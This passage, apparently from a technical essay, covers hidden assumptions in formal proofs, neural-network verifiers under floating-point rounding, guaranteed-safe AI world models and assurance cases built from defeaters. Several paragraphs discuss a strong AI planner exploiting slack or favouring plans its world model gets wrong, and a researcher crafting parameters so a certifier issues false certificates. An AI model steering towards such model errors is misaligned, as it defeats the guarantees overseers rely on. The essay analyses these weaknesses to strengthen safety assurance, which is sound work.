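| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The ERAN figures are generous because Murray's set-up undercounts ERAN's rounding errors and requires it to cover a smaller set of perturbations. Accounting for rounding did not reduce the number of images either tool certified in double precision, but neither could certify any in 16-bit precision. Other widely used verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume real arithmetic.

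Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried eight general-purpose verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers. One program concerns SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic. In single precision it can decrease, for example from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the other 86%. They also need assumptions about the program's mathematical library, since results differ between implementations.

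### Publishing what a proof assumes

Jia and Rinard recommended that verifiers state what they require of the software that runs the network. The list for seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its C code implements its specification, is a good model. Its developers say the proof assumes that some hand-written assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct, that the processor's caches are managed correctly, that the hardware works as described, and that no device bypasses the kernel to write directly to memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which somebody infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

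Such entries differ from axioms because users can check what each one describes. An engineer who reads the entry on devices can switch off direct memory access or restrict it in hardware. Most of the entries are not formulas in the proof. For example, the kernel's model has no clock precise enough to express a timing channel, so somebody had to notice the omission and write it down.

An axiom list can leave out assumptions that a proof depends on, as it does for Murray's Rocq development. The development depends on at most 16 axioms, ten about matrix norms and the rest from Rocq's standard library. The assumptions that the computer rounds each operation to the nearest value, and that it keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero, are in the definitions instead, and Murray describes them in prose. The second assumption matters in practice because the TensorFlow software he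 used elsewhere does replace very small numbers with zero. He extended the theory to that case on paper but not in Rocq. He also notes that the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program.

*TorchLean* (2026) presents a system for formalising neural networks in Lean, whose kernel cannot reason about the computer's own floating-point numbers without extra assumptions. The paper includes a similar table, which gives the purpose of each kind of arithmetic and what a user has to trust.

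A published list of assumptions can contain only those its authors noticed, and readers may ignore it. The certifier that Murray tested came with a warning about real arithmetic, but its proof would not have stopped anyone from using the certificates for a floating-point network. The list is mainly useful for helping testers decide where to look.

### Testing where the proof stops

The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools that contained the 16 bugs were typically a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a toolkit, PK, that tests only these parts. For Verdi, it connects small test programs directly to the shim layer, leaving out the verified code, and checks that messages and logs arrive intact. During these checks, it duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns errors an operating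 system is allowed to return.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but Fonseca and colleagues designed it after seeing them, so this result doesn't estimate how many new bugs it would find. It misses the stack overflow because the faults it injects affect messages and files but not memory.

The toolkit tests specifications by disabling random pieces of code and running the verifier again. If the program still verifies, either the code was unnecessary or the specification is too weak. On three IronFleet functions, the toolkit needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled duplicate handling and still verified. This test complements a core, which identifies parts of the program that the specification does not constrain but does not show whether the specification should constrain them.

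Testing at the boundary works well when somebody knows what the verified part requires from its surroundings. An engineer testing the braking system might check that the sensors detect objects at 30 m, that the brakes reach 5 m/s² and that the reaction time stays below a second. All three tests could pass using only stationary obstacles.

### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Trace validation checks whether the model allows the sequence of states recorded in a log from the real system. Engineers use it with specifications in TLA+, a language for describing transition systems. Suppose a test vehicle records its speed and its distance from the obstacle every tenth of a second. At 10 m/s, the distance in the model shrinks by 1 m between records. If the logged distance drops from 30 m to 28.5 m, no step of the model matches it, and the engineers learn that something besides the vehicle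 is moving.

Checking logged runs against the model can find an omission that nobody suspected, which the other methods rarely do, but it depends on what the log contains. If the vehicle records only speed and braking, the same run fits the model. A log of the Wi-Fi handshake's messages would not show a device installing the same key twice. When a log lacks a variable that the model has, the checker searches for values that make the run fit, and it may accept the run for the wrong reason.

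The check also covers only what happened during recording. Months of logs from an empty test track would agree with the braking model. Logs from naturally trained networks would show rounding errors, but not the much larger errors that Murray produced by altering the parameters.

A model that allows everything passes every check of this kind, but nobody can prove anything useful from it. Loosening a model to fit the logs can break the proof, and tightening it to recover the proof can exclude real runs, so both checks are worth repeating whenever the model changes.

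### Adding the missing variable

Once someone notices an omission, the earlier methods can measure how much it matters. In the braking example, let u be the obstacle's approach speed. The distance needed becomes v·t + v²/(2a) + u·(t + v/a), because the obstacle keeps moving until the vehicle has stopped. Without a limit on u, no set of premises is sufficient, so the engineers add P8, "the obstacle approaches at no more than 5 m/s".

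| Premise | Obstacle stands still | Obstacle approaches at up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| P1: speed at most 10 m/s | MAY | irrelevant |
| P2, P3, P4: reaction, brakes, sensors | MUST | MUST |
| P5: speed at most 8 m/s | MAY | MUST |
| P6: mass at most 2,000 kg | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| P8: obstacle speed at most 5 m/s | not in the model | MUST |

The 8 m/s limit looked optional in the old model, and an engineer might have dropped it in favour of the 10 m/s limit. In the new model it is indispensable, because a vehicle needs 35 m at 10 m/s and 27.4 m at 8 m/s. Omitting a variable can therefore also lead to listed premises being misclassified.

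The new variable may also change which safety property a team wants to prove. "Stops within its sensor range" was a reasonable definition of safety for an obstacle that stands still, but a moving obstacle, such as a cyclist, may run into the vehicle a second later even if the vehicle stops in time.

Adding a variable to a model tests only an assumption that somebody thought to question. The new model still assumes a flat road and an obstacle that doesn't speed up. The Tamarin model includes repeated numbers because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found the attack.

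### What this means for AI world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rightly want the world model in guaranteed-safe AI to err by allowing too much behaviour. A model that lets an obstacle move at any speed it could plausibly reach does not depend on predicting its path. But if the obstacle's speed has no upper limit, no vehicle is safe, so somebody has to choose a limit and justify it. Similarly, if a model represents a person as a set of possible behaviours, somebody has to decide what the set leaves out.

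Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can build such a model for the harms that matter most. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body and accurate measurements of its state, and nobody has either. The distributed systems give this objection some support. They ran on networks and disks that engineers had designed and documented, and their developers were experts in verification, but 11 bugs still came from mistaken beliefs about those environments or about resource limits. An AI system that trades, negotiates or gives medical advice acts in an environment that is much less well documented.

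The same cases also support Dalrymple and colleagues. The proofs appear to have eliminated the protocol bugs, which are among the hardest to find by testing, and most of the remaining bugs were in a small amount of code that people could examine. When researchers found the gaps in the Wi-Fi and floating-point proofs, they could state exactly what was missing, extend the models and prove new results. Without an explicit world model, developers would have fewer ways to find out which of their beliefs were wrong.

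Much of the disagreement depends on how hard the AI system searches for plans. Murray's ordinary networks had enough slack to absorb the rounding that the certifier ignored, and the false certificates became a practical problem only after he chose parameters to exploit that rounding. A planner can use up slack without intending harm. Suppose it picks the fastest speed at which the braking formula still gives a stopping distance within 30 m, about 13 m/s. At that speed, an obstacle approaching at 0.1 m/s would break the guarantee. At 8 m/s, the vehicle could cope with an obstacle approaching at 6 m/s.

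Dalrymple and colleagues give the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ for an imperfect model, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step. Logs of ordinary operation can be used to estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary situations, but the bound needs an ε that holds in the situations the AI system steers towards. A strong planner will favour plans that look good partly because the model is wrong about them. Estimating ε for those situations would require testing the model on the planner's choices, including ones that nobody wants to try in reality.

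One way around the difficulty is to restrict the world so that the model's assumptions hold, instead of enlarging the model. Szász and colleagues expect verifiers that are sound for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations, which engineers can enforce on a machine they control. Similarly, a fence around a factory robot makes it true that nobody enters. An AI system that designs microchips also has a more predictable environment than one that advises a government. ARIA's choice of cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications fits this pattern, although attackers in cybersecurity will look for whatever the model leaves out.

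An AI system's operators can also run trace validation continuously, comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler controller when they disagree. The vehicle would brake as soon as the distance to an obstacle shrank faster than its own speed would account for. This reveals some unlisted assumptions while there is still time to act, but only if the sensors measure something the missing variable affects and the simpler controller is safe in the situation the model failed to describe. A vehicle already travelling at 13 m/s when it notices a cyclist coming towards it at 5 m/s needs a gap of about 48 m to stop in time, and it has only 30 m.

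## Defeaters and confidence arguments in assurance cases

An engineer who suspects that a cyclist might ride towards the vehicle, or that the road might be wet, can record these doubts in an assurance case but not in the braking proof. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of autonomous vehicles and medical devices often have to produce one before deploying a system, and regulators may review it. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence such as a test report or a proof.

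### Where a proof fits in

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a network of safety engineers, defines a common notation for this, called GSN, in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The software maker Astah briefly defines GSN's main nodes in its manual, *Model Elements in GSN*.

| Node | Content | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
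| Goal | A claim | The vehicle stops within its sensor range |
| Strategy | How smaller goals support a larger one | Prove the claim in a model, then show that the vehicle fits the model |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The proof; the brake test report |
| Context | Information needed to read a claim | The vehicle drives on public roads |
| Assumption | A statement that the argument deliberately leaves unsupported | Obstacles stand still |
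| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why the team models braking as constant |

The premises of a proof are not necessarily assumptions in this sense. The braking proof takes P3 (deceleration at least 5 m/s²) as true, but in the assurance case P3 is a goal that needs evidence of its own. A simple version of the case looks like this:

```text
G1  The vehicle stops within its sensor range
    G2  In the model, this follows from P1 to P4
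        evidence: the proof
    G3  Speed is at most 10 m/s (P1)
        evidence: speed limiter tests
    G4  Reaction time is at most 1 s (P2)
        evidence: timing logs
    G5  Deceleration is at least 5 m/s² (P3)
        evidence: brake tests
        G6  Mass is at most 2,000 kg (P6)
            evidence: weighing
    G7  Sensor range is at least 30 m (P4)
        evidence: bench tests
    G8  The model describes the vehicle and its surroundings
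        assumption: obstacles stand still
```

The proof supports only G2. Everything else in the list depends on measurement or judgement.

The mass limit P6 is irrelevant to the proof, but it belongs here because the brake tests provide little evidence about a vehicle heavier than the one the team tested.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) divides defeaters by what they attack.

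| Kind | What it attacks | Example against G5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | On a wet road the vehicle decelerates at only 4 m/s² |
| Undermining | The evidence | The instrument in the brake tests was badly calibrated |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The testers used only dry roads |

The wet road appears twice because the right kind of defeater depends on what the engineers know. If somebody has measured 4 m/s² on a wet road, the claim is false and the team has to change either the claim or the brakes. If they know only that the tests were on dry roads, the claim may still be true, and the next step is to test on wet ones.

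*Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) applies the scheme to a formal proof. The evidence is a proof that a statement Q holds in a model M, and the claim is that the real system has a property P. The paper lists five doubts that remain even when the proof looks perfect. The last column of the table below gives a way to test each doubt.

| Doubt | Kind | How to test it |
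|---|---|---|
| The proof has a bug | Undermining | Run an independent proof checker |
| Q does not say the same as P | Undercutting | Have people read the statement |
| The model's structure or environment does not match the system | Undercutting | Compare recorded runs with the model |
| The model's parameters do not match the system | Undercutting | Measure them and compute the margins |
| Nobody can prove even trivial properties of the model | Undercutting | Check that its states are reachable |

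In one of their examples, a proof shows that an unauthenticated user cannot reach the "start engine" state in a model of a car's authentication protocol. To answer doubts about the model, the assurance case includes three pieces of evidence: a tool derived the model from the actual code, every state can be reached, and the property could not be proved in earlier versions of the model. The last is good evidence because it suggests that the model can reveal a fault.

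Goodenough and Weinstock's other example is a physical triangle with sides of 3 and 4 units and a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side is 5. The claim in the case is that it lies within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence. But the sides are known only to within 0.02, and the angle to within one degree, each with 99% confidence. When they carried these errors through the calculation, they had only 66% confidence that the third side was within 0.02 of 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, so measuring the angle better would raise confidence the most.

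### Arguing by elimination

Engineers can also build the whole case out of defeaters. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned this idea into a method for assurance cases called eliminative argumentation. Engineers begin with the claim that the system is unsafe, list the ways it could be unsafe, and try to refute each one. A branch of the argument ends where no doubt is left, for example at an inference step that is a tautology.

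For the braking example, the minimal cut sets give part of the list of reasons the guarantee can be lost: P2, P3 or P4 is false, or P1 and P5 are both false. This part is complete, since every countermodel violates all the members of some cut set. The remaining reasons are that the proof or the model is wrong, and no tool can list every way a model may be wrong.

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein measure confidence by counting eliminated doubts. If engineers have identified eight doubts and eliminated seven, the confidence is 7|8, which is not a fraction or a probability. The notation shows where the confidence comes from, but the count treats every doubt alike. A team could reach 99|100 by thinking up and dismissing many trivial doubts while the doubt about the wet road remains unresolved.

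BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products, says it used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification, after using GSN and Bayesian networks in earlier years. It says the method makes a case more honest because engineers can doubt the argument's structure as well as each piece of evidence. Auditors had also accepted the earlier cases, so certification alone does not show that the new method is better.

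### Investigating a doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a framework that keeps the positive form of the argument and adds a systematic search for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give rules for recording defeaters and working out their effects. Their standard is indefeasible confidence, which means that there are no overlooked or unresolved doubts that could change the verdict. A defeater goes through these stages:

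1. Somebody attaches a doubt to any node of the case. It may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here".
2. An investigator either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific claim, and builds an argument for or against that claim beneath it.
3. If the defeater is true, the team changes the case, and perhaps the system, and marks the defeater as addressed.
4. If the defeater is false, it no longer affects the case but stays in the record for later reviewers who have the same doubt.
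5. If the defeater is true but its risk is insignificant, the team can accept it as a residual risk, with a written reason that covers both likelihood and impact.

Each claim in the case has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. These rules cover most cases:

- An assumption counts as true, and a claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported.
- A larger claim is true if all the claims directly beneath it are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
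- A defeater that turns out to be false has no effect. Any other defeater makes its target unsupported, however much evidence the target has.

Suppose a reviewer attaches "a wet road lowers the deceleration" to G5, and wet-road tests then measure 4 m/s².

| Stage | Defeater | G5 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | none | true | true |
| The reviewer raises the doubt | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
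| Tests measure 4 m/s² | true | unsupported | unsupported |
| The team changes G5 to 3.5 m/s² and repeats the proof | addressed | true | true |

The doubt removes G5 and G1 as soon as somebody raises it. It does not affect G2, G3, G4, G6, G7 or G8, so the team does not have to repeat the sensor or timing tests. The repair works because the guarantee holds for braking as weak as 2.5 m/s² when the other premises are at their limits. At 3.5 m/s² the vehicle needs 24.3 m to stop, which is within its 30 m range.

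After the tests, G1 is unsupported but has not been shown to be false. Concluding that it is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because a vehicle that violates P3 may still stop in time.

The team could instead try to refute the defeater by attaching a second one to it, such as "the vehicle only drives inside a warehouse". Somebody might answer with a third, "cleaners mop the warehouse floor every evening". Bloomfield and colleagues accept such chains if each defeater raises a new concern, but a chain that merely alternates between a claim and its denial achieves nothing.

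### Weak points in the tracing

The third rule makes doubts easy to raise and hard to ignore, which I think is right for a safety case. But the tracing is only as good as the structure of the argument, which can mislead in several ways.

A larger claim needs every claim listed beneath it, so a defeater against a dispensable premise defeats the larger claim just as one against a MUST premise does. If the team listed P5 (speed at most 8 m/s) beside P1, a doubt about P5 would defeat G1, even though the proof works without P5. The team can avoid this by listing only the premises in one minimal sufficient set.

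Suppose a system has two redundant subsystems, A and B, and is safe if either works. The assurance case has to show safety when A works alone, when B works alone, and when both work, since they might interfere with each other. Claiming "A works or B works" and then arguing only for A is not enough because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which one will be working.

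The rules also spread doubt only upwards. Suppose a reviewer objects that G1 is the wrong claim, because a cyclist may hit the vehicle after it has stopped. The rules mark G1 as unsupported but leave G2 untouched, although the proof may now be about the wrong property. Bloomfield and colleagues considered spreading doubt downwards, but concluded that any rule for this would be open to dispute.

An assumption counts as true until somebody challenges it. In the table above, G1 is true in the first row even though the case assumes that obstacles stand still. A reviewer can attach a defeater to this assumption because the case states it explicitly, which would be impossible if it were only implicit in the stopping-distance formula.

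GSN has a similar mechanism in an extension for counter-arguments. According to the tool manual *Dialectic Extension*, counter goals and counter solutions challenge other elements, and a user can mark an element as defeated. Experts must then judge how this affects the rest of the argument. Assurance 2.0 can automate more of this. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses the reasoning engine s(CASP), and Bloomfield and colleagues translate their rules for it. A claim then holds if the claims beneath it hold and the engine can show that its defeaters are false. When Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, their graphical tool did not yet support the rules for false claims.

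### Does the evidence bear on the claim?

An undercutting doubt often comes from confusing a measurement with what it means. Assurance 2.0 separates the measured claim, such as "the vehicle decelerated at 5 m/s² or more in every test", from the useful claim that the vehicle will decelerate at that rate on the roads it uses.

To judge how well evidence supports a useful claim, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is Good's confirmation measure. If the only worry is how a vehicle behaves on wet roads, a dry-road test is about as likely to succeed whether or not the worry is justified. The ratio is then about 1 and the measure about 0, so the test gives essentially no support on this point, however often the team repeats it.

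A wet-road test might succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Success is then 19 times as likely if the claim is true, which is strong support for it. A failed test would be equally strong evidence against it. Engineers do not need exact figures, because they can usually identify a useless test by asking whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.

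### Keeping the record up to date

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, argue that engineers record defeaters too inconsistently for anyone to audit them later. They reviewed 46 papers, extracted 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a one-page card around six questions. A card for the wet road might read:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Deceleration may fall below 5 m/s² on wet roads; a reviewer noticed it in the brake test report |
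| When? | During certification, in version 2 of the case |
| Who? | A tyre engineer |
| Why? | All brake tests took place on dry roads, and the guarantee fails without P3 |
| Where? | Public roads in rain; brakes and tyres |
| How? | Wet-road tests measured 4 m/s²; G5 now says 3.5 m/s²; ice remains a risk; look again if the tyres change |

Some of the criteria are easy to overlook, such as recording the expertise of the person who raised the defeater and keeping arguments that the team rejected. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies but left user tests to later work, so it is not yet clear whether the cards save reviewers time.

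The proof can help most with the last entry, which specifies when the team should look again. The vehicle now needs 24.3 m, so new sensors with a range of 25 m would require a change to G7 but would not endanger the guarantee, while a range of 24 m would endanger it. Engineers who compute such limits in advance can tell which changes to the vehicle reopen the case. They have to recompute the limits after each change, because a change that reduces one margin also reduces the others.

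### How much doubt reaches the conclusion

Even a closed case, in which every doubt has an answer, leaves some uncertainty about each claim. In a valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If those probabilities are 2% for P2, 5% for P3, 1% for P4 and 10% each for P1 and P5, the conclusion has at most a 28% chance of being false.

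This is more pessimistic than necessary, because the guarantee can hold without P1 or without P5. Adams and Levine proved a tighter bound in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975). It multiplies each premise's doubt by a weight, which is one over the size of the smallest minimal cut set containing the premise, and adds up the results. A premise in no minimal cut set has weight zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) calls this weight the premise's degree of essentialness.

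| Premise | Doubt | Smallest minimal cut set | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10% | {P1, P5} | 5% |
| P2 | 2% | {P2} | 2% |
| P3 | 5% | {P3} | 5% |
| P4 | 1% | {P4} | 1% |
| P5 | 10% | {P1, P5} | 5% |
| P6 | any | none | 0 |
| Total | 28% without P6 | | 18% |

The reason is short:

1. Suppose the conclusion is false. The premises that are true cannot then be sufficient, so the false ones include a whole minimal cut set. Call its size n.
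2. Each member of that set has a smallest cut set of size n or less, so its weight is at least 1/n. The weights of the n members add up to at least 1.
3. So whenever the conclusion is false, the weights of the false premises add up to at least 1.
4. The average of that total over all possible situations is therefore at least the probability that the conclusion is false. The average is also the sum of the doubts times their weights, which is the bound.

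The exact maximum can be lower than this bound. Adams and Levine show how to find it by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a sum under linear constraints. If the doubt about P1 is only 4% and the doubt about P5 stays at 10%, the weighted sum is 15% but the exact maximum is 12%, because P1 and P5 cannot both be false more often than P1 is false.

### What independence adds

Adams and Levine did not assume that premises fail independently, because that would be another assumption about the world. In the braking example, assuming independence for P1 to P4 would reduce the doubt from relying on them only slightly, from 18% to about 17%.

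Independence matters much more for the repaired aircraft design. The estimate that the design loses its guarantee on about 3 flights in a million assumed that the altimeters fail independently. Without that assumption, each altimeter's doubt of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of one half, so the bound is 1.5 flights in 1,000, which is 500 times as high. The design would reach this bound if its altimeters only ever failed in pairs.

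That is worse than the 1 flight in 1,000 for a single altimeter. Nearly all the benefit of the redundancy therefore comes from the independence assumption. This assumption appears in no core, so engineers should add it to the case as a claim with its own evidence. Adams and Levine show that if all the premises have the same doubt, redundancy can never bring the maximum below that doubt.

They also discuss a survey in which each of 1,000 people has a 2% chance of being recorded wrongly as a Democrat. If all 1,000 are recorded as Democrats, one can conclude with at most 20% doubt that more than 900 really are. If the errors are independent, the doubt is almost zero. They suggest calling a valid inference "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion is hardly justified without assuming independence.

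Long lists without redundancy have the opposite problem. If a guarantee needs 100 premises to all be true and each has a 1% doubt, the doubts add up to 100%, so the conclusion might be certainly false even though each premise is almost certainly true. Similarly, in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but one is certain to win.

The 18% bound for the braking example also covers only the listed premises. It leaves out G8, the claim that the model describes the vehicle and its surroundings. G8 forms a cut set by itself, so its doubt is added in full. If the engineers give it 15%, the bound rises to 33%, and G8 becomes the largest single contribution. Doubt about whether the proof itself is correct also adds to the bound, though usually much less.

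### Should engineers put numbers on confidence?

Assurance 2.0 includes a calculation of this kind. By default, the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the claims directly beneath it, though users can replace the result with their own judgement. For the braking proof, this would give 28% if a team listed all five relevant premises. Reducing the list to a minimal sufficient set first would give Adams and Levine's 18% without any weights.

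Critics of techniques that express confidence as a number object that there is little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results when practising safety engineers use it. Those who propose a technique usually show one example in which the answer looks plausible, and seldom test it in a controlled experiment or against historical cases. Some techniques also give implausible answers when others try them on new examples.

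Bloomfield and colleagues reply, in effect, by limiting how the numbers are used. They say a team should first establish that the argument is sound and has no open defeaters. The team can then use the numbers to spread its effort evenly, or to decide how much less evidence is acceptable for a lower-risk system, but not to decide whether the case is good enough. Goodenough and colleagues count doubts instead of using probabilities.

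The Adams and Levine bound avoids part of the criticism because it is a theorem, so its result is never too low for the doubts one enters. But it gives no way to estimate those doubts. Brake tests can support a figure of 5% for P3, but no comparable data exist for the claim that a model leaves out nothing important. I would trust such a calculation to rank the listed premises, but I would not quote 18% to a regulator as the probability that the vehicle fails to stop.

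The ranking is useful for choosing what to test. Removing one percentage point of doubt from P3 lowers the bound by a full point, while removing the same amount from P1 lowers it by half a point.

### Defeaters from language models

Finding defeaters takes imagination as well as expertise, and several researchers have tried using language models to do it. *SmartGSN* (2024), which presents an online tool for managing assurance cases, lists three earlier efforts. *CoDefeater* (2024) notes that one of these proposed the idea without measuring how well it works, and tests it in two case studies. These test whether the approach is feasible, but not whether models express defeaters correctly in any particular notation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses eliminative argumentation, which has rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters.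 The models in these studies are now several generations old, so the studies are better evidence that the task suits language models than of what current systems can do.

A bad suggestion does more harm here than in a search for countermodels, where a proof checker rejects it. No program can check whether "the vehicle might meet black ice" is a fair objection, so a person has to decide. Under Assurance 2.0, every recorded doubt also leaves its target unsupported until a person has dealt with it. A model that produced hundreds of plausible doubts could therefore keep a case open indefinitely, and reviewers in a hurry might start dismissing them without thought. A team could avoid this by keeping the suggestions in a separate list and attaching to the case only the ones a person finds credible.

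The suggestions are most useful for claims like G8. Solvers can already enumerate the ways the listed premises may fail, but they cannot propose something unlisted, such as a moving obstacle or a mopped floor. Testing models on omissions that experts once missed, such as the reinstalled Wi-Fi key, would therefore be more informative than counting how many defeaters they reproduce from a finished case. The test would have to use omissions that were not in the model's training data.

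### Safety cases for AI systems

A guarantee about an AI system relative to a world model would have the same role in a safety case as the braking proof. It would support one claim, and the claim that the world model describes reality would need other evidence. All five doubts that Goodenough and Weinstock list apply. Another doubt is that a strong planner favours plans that the model is wrong about. This doubt undercuts evidence from ordinary operation.

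*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The top claim has no support until the developers have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This is a strict condition for deployment, and it is harder to apply afterwards, when people discover new threats and vulnerabilities in a system already in use. If the rule were taken literally, the whole case would lose its support each time somebody reported a new way around a safeguard.

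The paper therefore proposes a way to prioritize defeaters, so that a developer can investigate new ones quickly and deal with the most significant ones early. Cut sets could help with this where part of the case rests on a proof. A defeater against a premise that is a cut set by itself, as P3 is, removes the guarantee immediately. If a defeater affects one of two independent safeguards, the guarantee still holds, but the developer should immediately check the other safeguard and whether the same attack would defeat both.
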